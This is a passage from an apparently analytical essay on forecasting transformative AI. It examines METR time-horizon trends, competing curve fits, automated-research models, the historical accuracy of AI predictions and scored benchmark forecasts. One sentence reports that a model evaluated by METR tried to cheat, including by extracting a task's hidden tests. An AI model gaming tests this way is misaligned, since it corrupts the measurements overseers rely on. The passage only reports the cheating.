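The human timings add further uncertainty. METR's main analysis treats each task's length as known exactly, even if only a few people attempted it, and ignores people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without those simplifications. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

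A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast date by only four months at the new rate and eight at the old one. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned better programmers to the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would be longer than measured, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

Timing people on tasks also gets slower and more expensive as models improve. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less, and models had nearly exhausted even the expanded set by early 2026. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take a month would require about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work. If the fast trend continued, METR would need those tasks by September 2027. It could instead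 ask experts to guess how long the tasks take, but the trend would then partly reflect their guesses.

Models have also started to exploit flaws in the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting a task's hidden tests.

### A curve that levels off

Exponential growth and the start of an S-shaped curve look much alike. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models:

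$$h(d) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

Here *d* is the release date and *γ* is the level at which horizons stop growing. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half of *γ*. Ge and colleagues estimated that horizons had already passed this point, on 6 June 2025.

METR had rejected curves of this kind because it saw no slowdown and because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues replied that their curve fitted the horizons much better, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They also acknowledged the comparison was unfair. They had chosen their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, which depend almost entirely on the few most recent models. METR had minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm, which gives a miss by a factor of two the same weight in 2019 as in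 2025.

Ge and colleagues preferred a model that multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its ability to reason at length. They proved that a product of several such curves, each starting after the previous one, can grow rapidly for a long time and then flatten after the final one. On this view, METR's straight line reflects separate inventions that happened to arrive in time to sustain it, and it will continue only if more arrive. Their fit put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

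The simple curve failed almost at once. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If it was near the curve, the curve's ceiling was below 4.6 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 but is missing from the fitted data. The interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours means that Opus 4.5 may have been below the ceiling, but the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and the 27 hours for November 2026 leave little doubt that the ceiling was too low.

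The two-part model also did badly, though the evidence about its predicted plateau covers only a few months. According to the model, basic ability had begun to level off in late 2024, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster from early 2026. METR's original exponential was also wrong because it was too slow. Doubling GPT-5's August 2025 horizon every seven months gives about 11 hours by November 2026, less than half of what METR measured.

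These results don't refute the general argument. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and they thought continued exponential growth was plausible. An S-shaped curve with a later inflection would also fit the newer data. Forecasters can't find that inflection in the data before it happens, so they have to judge whether another improvement as large as the one from reasoning models is likely.

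### From a time horizon to automated AI research

To forecast transformative AI from the length of tasks that AI can do, forecasters need to specify what length would be enough. The AI Futures Project does this for AI research, on the theory that AI systems able to do that research would soon develop the other capabilities needed.

Its model begins with coding, and the forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could take over all of an AI company's programming. This horizon can be far longer than any of the company's projects, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. In the model, horizons grow faster when effective compute does. The forecaster also decides whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, which might be true if the skills needed to manage a one-year project are nearly enough for a two-year one.

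Both choices greatly affect the date. The next table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and compares a constant doubling time with one that shrinks by 10 percent at each doubling. It leaves out the rest of the model.

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year | October 2028 | April 2028 |
| 100 work-years | September 2030 | February 2029 |

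With the shrinking doubling time, infinitely many doublings would take only 3.6/0.1, or 36 months. The horizon would become infinite in November 2029, so beyond a certain point, raising the required horizon hardly changes the date. Data on present models cannot show which column is right, because the two differ little over the first few doublings.

Automated coding then speeds up the growth of effective compute, which brings further automation, as in Davidson's model. This growth speeds up less than coding does, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. The skill of choosing good experiments, called research taste, has its own projected trend in the model. Once AI in the model is good enough at both coding and research taste, it becomes what the AI Futures Project calls a superhuman AI researcher. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on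 the world's best human researchers without AI.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues found that AI was speeding up AI progress more than their model had predicted. METR had just published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, or about 2 to the power 0.8. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

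They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. It moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues compared this with several simpler extrapolations:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
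| How much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |

All the forecasters now expected this milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

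None of the extrapolations in this last table starts from a time horizon. Forecasters first extrapolated the time horizon because they could measure it, but by late 2026 they relied more on direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research. These estimates are more closely related to the event forecasters want to date, but outsiders have more trouble checking them. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had removed from the public assessment had several plausible interpretations. The methods are also only partly independent of one another, because most use data from one company over about a year.

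Filtering the simulations does not fix the model either. The remaining simulations show futures the forecasters had considered very unlikely, and if the model's structure is wrong, these simulations share the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

The most important judgement in the update is how much of the acceleration comes from AI. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got a one-time boost from reinforcement learning, AI's share could be far below 80 percent. If it were 20 percent, a doubled pace of progress would mean AI had sped up research by only about 15 percent, less than Lifland and colleagues assumed for May.

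## How accurate trend forecasts have been

Since the 1950s, people have published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, and some of the predicted dates have passed. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI collected by the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Experts made 62 of these, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

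*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that experts' predicted dates for human-level AI varied about as much as amateurs' did. The standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for amateurs, excluding the few dates after 2100. About a third of the experts, and a slightly larger share of the amateurs, predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

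Muehlhauser (2016) quotes I. J. Good's 1959 guess that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 Good predicted 1978, which was 16 years away, and in 1970 he predicted about 1994, which was 24 years away. His forecasts look more like guesses than calculations because the time remaining stayed at about 20 years instead of shrinking as the years passed.

The sample makes this evidence weaker than it seems. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 individual forecasts in one version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from 1990s mailing lists, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Anyone in those interviews who forecast about 2030 by extrapolating the price of computing had a respectable reason for choosing a date 16 to 25 years away. Shane Legg's forecast of 2028, made at the end of 2011, was 17 years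 ahead and now looks better than most.

The famous optimists were also less typical than their fame suggests. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent expected it to take more than 50. Armstrong and Sotala counted each survey as one prediction, using the median answer, so this survey has the same weight in their data as one person's forecast in a magazine article.

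Still, Armstrong and Sotala had good reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge best when a task repeats and they get quick feedback, and people predicting when human-level AI will arrive have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which takes more work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, and Moore's law is their best example of it. A forecaster who argues from Moore's law to AI has to show that grind is enough, and many never tried. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 for which nobody could have predicted the date of a solution. The line between the two may be moving, though. Cotra reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics in the summer of 2026. If AI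 systems can find ideas by making enough attempts, more computing produces some insight too.

Credentials would not have helped a reader choose between forecasters. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI had built computers and founded information theory. They expected that in one summer ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, correctly argued in 1965 that the field's optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues concede that the Dartmouth group should have been the more reliable source by every reasonable measure.

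### How error grows with distance

Price records allow a much better test of extrapolation. Researchers can make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, with records of 10 to 39 years.

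They compared six formulas. A generalised Moore's law has cost falling by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, has cost falling by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law predicted best, but Moore's was close behind, because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially:

$$\text{cost} \propto e^{-at}, \quad \text{production} \propto e^{gt} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{cost} \propto \text{production}^{-a/g}$$

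While *g* stays constant, Moore's law and Wright's law are the same curve. Scaling laws resemble Wright's law because they tie progress to effort, whereas a graph of capability against release date resembles Moore's law. The two kinds of forecast diverge only when growth in effort changes, for example if spending on training levels off. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction. Agreement between a forecast from dates and a forecast from compute is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

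Nagy and colleagues dropped a formula that combined both laws because it predicted very badly, even though it fitted past data well. With the remaining five formulas, prediction errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. Let *y* be the logarithm of a technology's cost. In their model, it changes each year by a constant drift *μ* plus a random shock *n*, whose standard deviation is *K*:

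$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

This is a random walk with drift. It differs from a straight line with scatter around it, because a bad year sets the technology back for good and the next year starts from the new level. The forecaster estimates *μ* as the average change over the past *m* years and extends it *τ* years from the latest cost. Measured in units of *K*, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

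The *τ* inside the brackets comes from unavoidable future shocks. The other term comes from errors in estimating the drift, and it grows with the square of the forecast distance but shrinks as the data record gets longer. The fraction in front is there because *K* also has to be estimated.

Suppose one trend has a 50-year record and another has a six-year record, and a forecaster projects both five years ahead. The expected squared errors are

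$$\frac{49}{47}\left(5 + \frac{25}{50}\right) \approx 5.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5}{3}\left(5 + \frac{25}{6}\right) \approx 15.3$$

Their square roots give typical errors of 2.4 and 3.9 times *K*. The table repeats the calculation for other distances.

| Years ahead | Typical error, 50-year record | Typical error, six-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 *K* | 1.4 *K* |
| 5 | 2.4 *K* | 3.9 *K* |
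| 10 | 3.5 *K* | 6.7 *K* |
| 20 | 5.4 *K* | 12.0 *K* |

The cost of transistors, for example, fell about 39 percent a year (a drift of −0.50), with a *K* of 0.24. At that rate, it would fall 12-fold over five years. A typical forecast error over that period would be a factor of 1.8 (1.1 years of progress) with the long record and 2.6 (1.9 years) with the short one.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five years of changes. Errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but were larger because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Allowing for this raises both errors in the five-year example by about 30 percent. At the longest distances, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Solar panel prices had fallen about 10 percent a year, but even with 33 years of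 data, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Among the fast ones, the noise *K* was roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. If that ratio holds, the typical error of a five-year forecast, measured in years of progress, doesn't depend on how fast the technology is improving. It is about 1.8 years when the forecast is based on 50 years of data and 3 years when it is based on six.

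AI capability trends have short records. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, though the graph includes dozens of models. In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so estimating it precisely requires more years of data, and adding more models per year helps little.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, longer records gave better forecasts, as expected if drifts are stable. For AI time horizons, however, the seven-month doubling time from the full record predicted late 2026 less accurately than the faster recent rate did. This is only one case so far, but it is a reason not to apply the formula to AI in the same way as to the prices of transistors or polyester. The formula assumes a single drift, and a lasting change in trend adds an error that can't be estimated from a short record.

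### Forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the company Hypermind for four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and about 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. On June 30, 2022, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 percent.

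The forecasters also underestimated progress on the MMLU exam and, slightly, on video recognition, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately altered pictures. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside their 90 percent intervals. Low effort may explain some of this, since the prize money averaged about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt had paid a respected forecasting team much more for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026, and the team gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50 percent by then.

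A year later the results were better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored new forecasts for June 2023. Accuracy on MATH had reached 69.6 percent, a little below Steinhardt's median forecast, while accuracy on MMLU was a little above the median forecast for that benchmark. Steinhardt had estimated how much each improvement that seemed likely, such as larger models and better prompting, would add. Most of these improvements happened, and the main omission was that larger models would also train on more data. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt noted that experts who register forecasts may be better at forecasting than the colleagues whose informal remarks had been so pessimistic the year before.

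The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose superforecasters had pushed Cotra's model out to 2090, had 169 participants. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability that participants had assigned to what actually happened:

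| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are not fully independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have underestimated all four. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

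Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that extended the current trend. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, and a program that predicted no change also did well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend.

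By the end of 2024, forecasters who followed AI closely had mostly adjusted their forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions from 421 people, largely readers of an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
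| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
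| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though the one for software repairs was too optimistic. The largest error was on revenue. Part of the cause was an outdated starting figure, since the companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion.

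### Forecasts that were too fast, and then too slow

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions about the rest of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after about three. The scenario was somewhat faster than its authors' median forecast, so the grade overstates the error in that forecast.

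One of the measures was how much AI speeds up AI research, and the forecast for it started too high. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before METR published a study that found AI tools were slowing programmers down. It later estimated that AI did not provide that much speed-up until late 2025. A forecaster who gets the growth about right can still score badly if nobody knows the current level.

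The same group then erred in the other direction. By November 2026 it found that AI had sped up research more than in nearly all of its August simulations. Cotra also underestimated the pace of progress, by her own assessment. In January 2026 she had listed an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI an 80 percent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of doing each harder one. When she scored the tasks in mid-August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

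Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by December. By August it had clearly done two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had arguably done two more. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable percentage, so the differences between areas are more informative. AI was far ahead of her forecast in mathematics and roughly on track in organising events. No AI system was known to have planned a wedding for 100 guests, and it was doubtful that one had planned even a child's birthday party. Cotra points out that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

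These records don't support a simple correction such as "expect more than the forecasters do". That correction would have helped in 2022 and 2026, but applying it to *AI 2027* in the spring of 2025 would have made an already fast forecast even faster.

Broader scorecards are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without a probability for each prediction, readers can't tell whether a 48 percent hit rate is good, because that depends on how bold the predictions were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly released models would fade.

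In most of these cases, forecasters graded themselves. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. The AI Futures Project gave its own scenario a low grade, which is more believable because it is unflattering. Cotra used two AI models for much of her grading, and their grades differed on the birthday party prediction.

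### How selection flatters a trend

People usually notice a trend after it has held for a while. Suppose researchers follow 32 measures, and each one still on trend has an even chance of staying there for another five years. After 15 years, about four will have stayed on trend throughout. Someone who discovers those four will see an unbroken 15-year trend in each, although each still has only an even chance of lasting another five years.

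Even careful studies are somewhat biased toward technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster early in the history of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. For decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep good records of products that succeed.

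A list of the trends that forecasters use in 2026 would make trends in AI look more durable than they have been, because it would leave out the abandoned ones. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute, for example, was once the best-known trend in the field, but few people now extrapolate it. Benchmarks disappear for a different reason, which is that researchers replace a test with a harder one once models score close to 100 percent. Scores on the new test start low and have plenty of room to rise.

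The target can also change after a forecast is made. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts of its models' persuasion risk. In 2023 a model that could run code scored 84.3 percent on MATH, well above the official record, and Steinhardt's readers argued about whether the score should count, since the rules barred calculators. Cotra had predicted that AI might write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. When AI systems proved new theorems but still explained them poorly, she called the prediction beaten "in spirit".

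Forecasts of "human-level AI" are even harder to judge than forecasts about a mathematics paper. To assign dates to 95 predictions, Armstrong had to treat forecasts of somewhat subhuman and superhuman machines as forecasts of the same thing. The 2022 tournament made Nick Bostrom the judge in one question, which was whether he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. The question has a clear answer, but that answer depends partly on Bostrom's judgment.

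### From a benchmark to a change in society

A correct benchmark forecast is evidence of how fast a capability is improving, but not of how much of it transformative AI requires. The arrival date depends on both. Suppose one forecaster expects transformative AI in 2030 and another in 2050, and both predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath for 2025. The actual score of 40.7 percent doesn't make either date more likely relative to the other.

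Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what a high score means for real work. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast higher scores than other respondents, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

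In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. On the evidence so far, short-run accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose whom to believe about the long run.

Past forecasts have also failed at this step, inferring a date from measurable inputs. Moravec was close on the price of computing and Cotra on the size of the largest training run of 2025, but these inputs did little to establish when AI would reach the predicted capabilities.

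Forecasts of social effects have missed in both directions. The 421 forecasters of 2025 were nearly right about research benchmarks, but they expected half the revenue that AI companies reached and more than three times the public concern. Revenue is closer to a social effect than a test score is, and it grew faster than enthusiasts expected, which counts against the view that benchmarks only overstate AI's abilities. But $30 billion a year is about 0.1 percent of US economic output. To predict a change like the industrial revolution, a forecaster has to extend the revenue curve by another factor of 100 to 1,000, into industries where regulation, physical work and customers' habits matter more than in software. No forecast covering that range has been scored yet.
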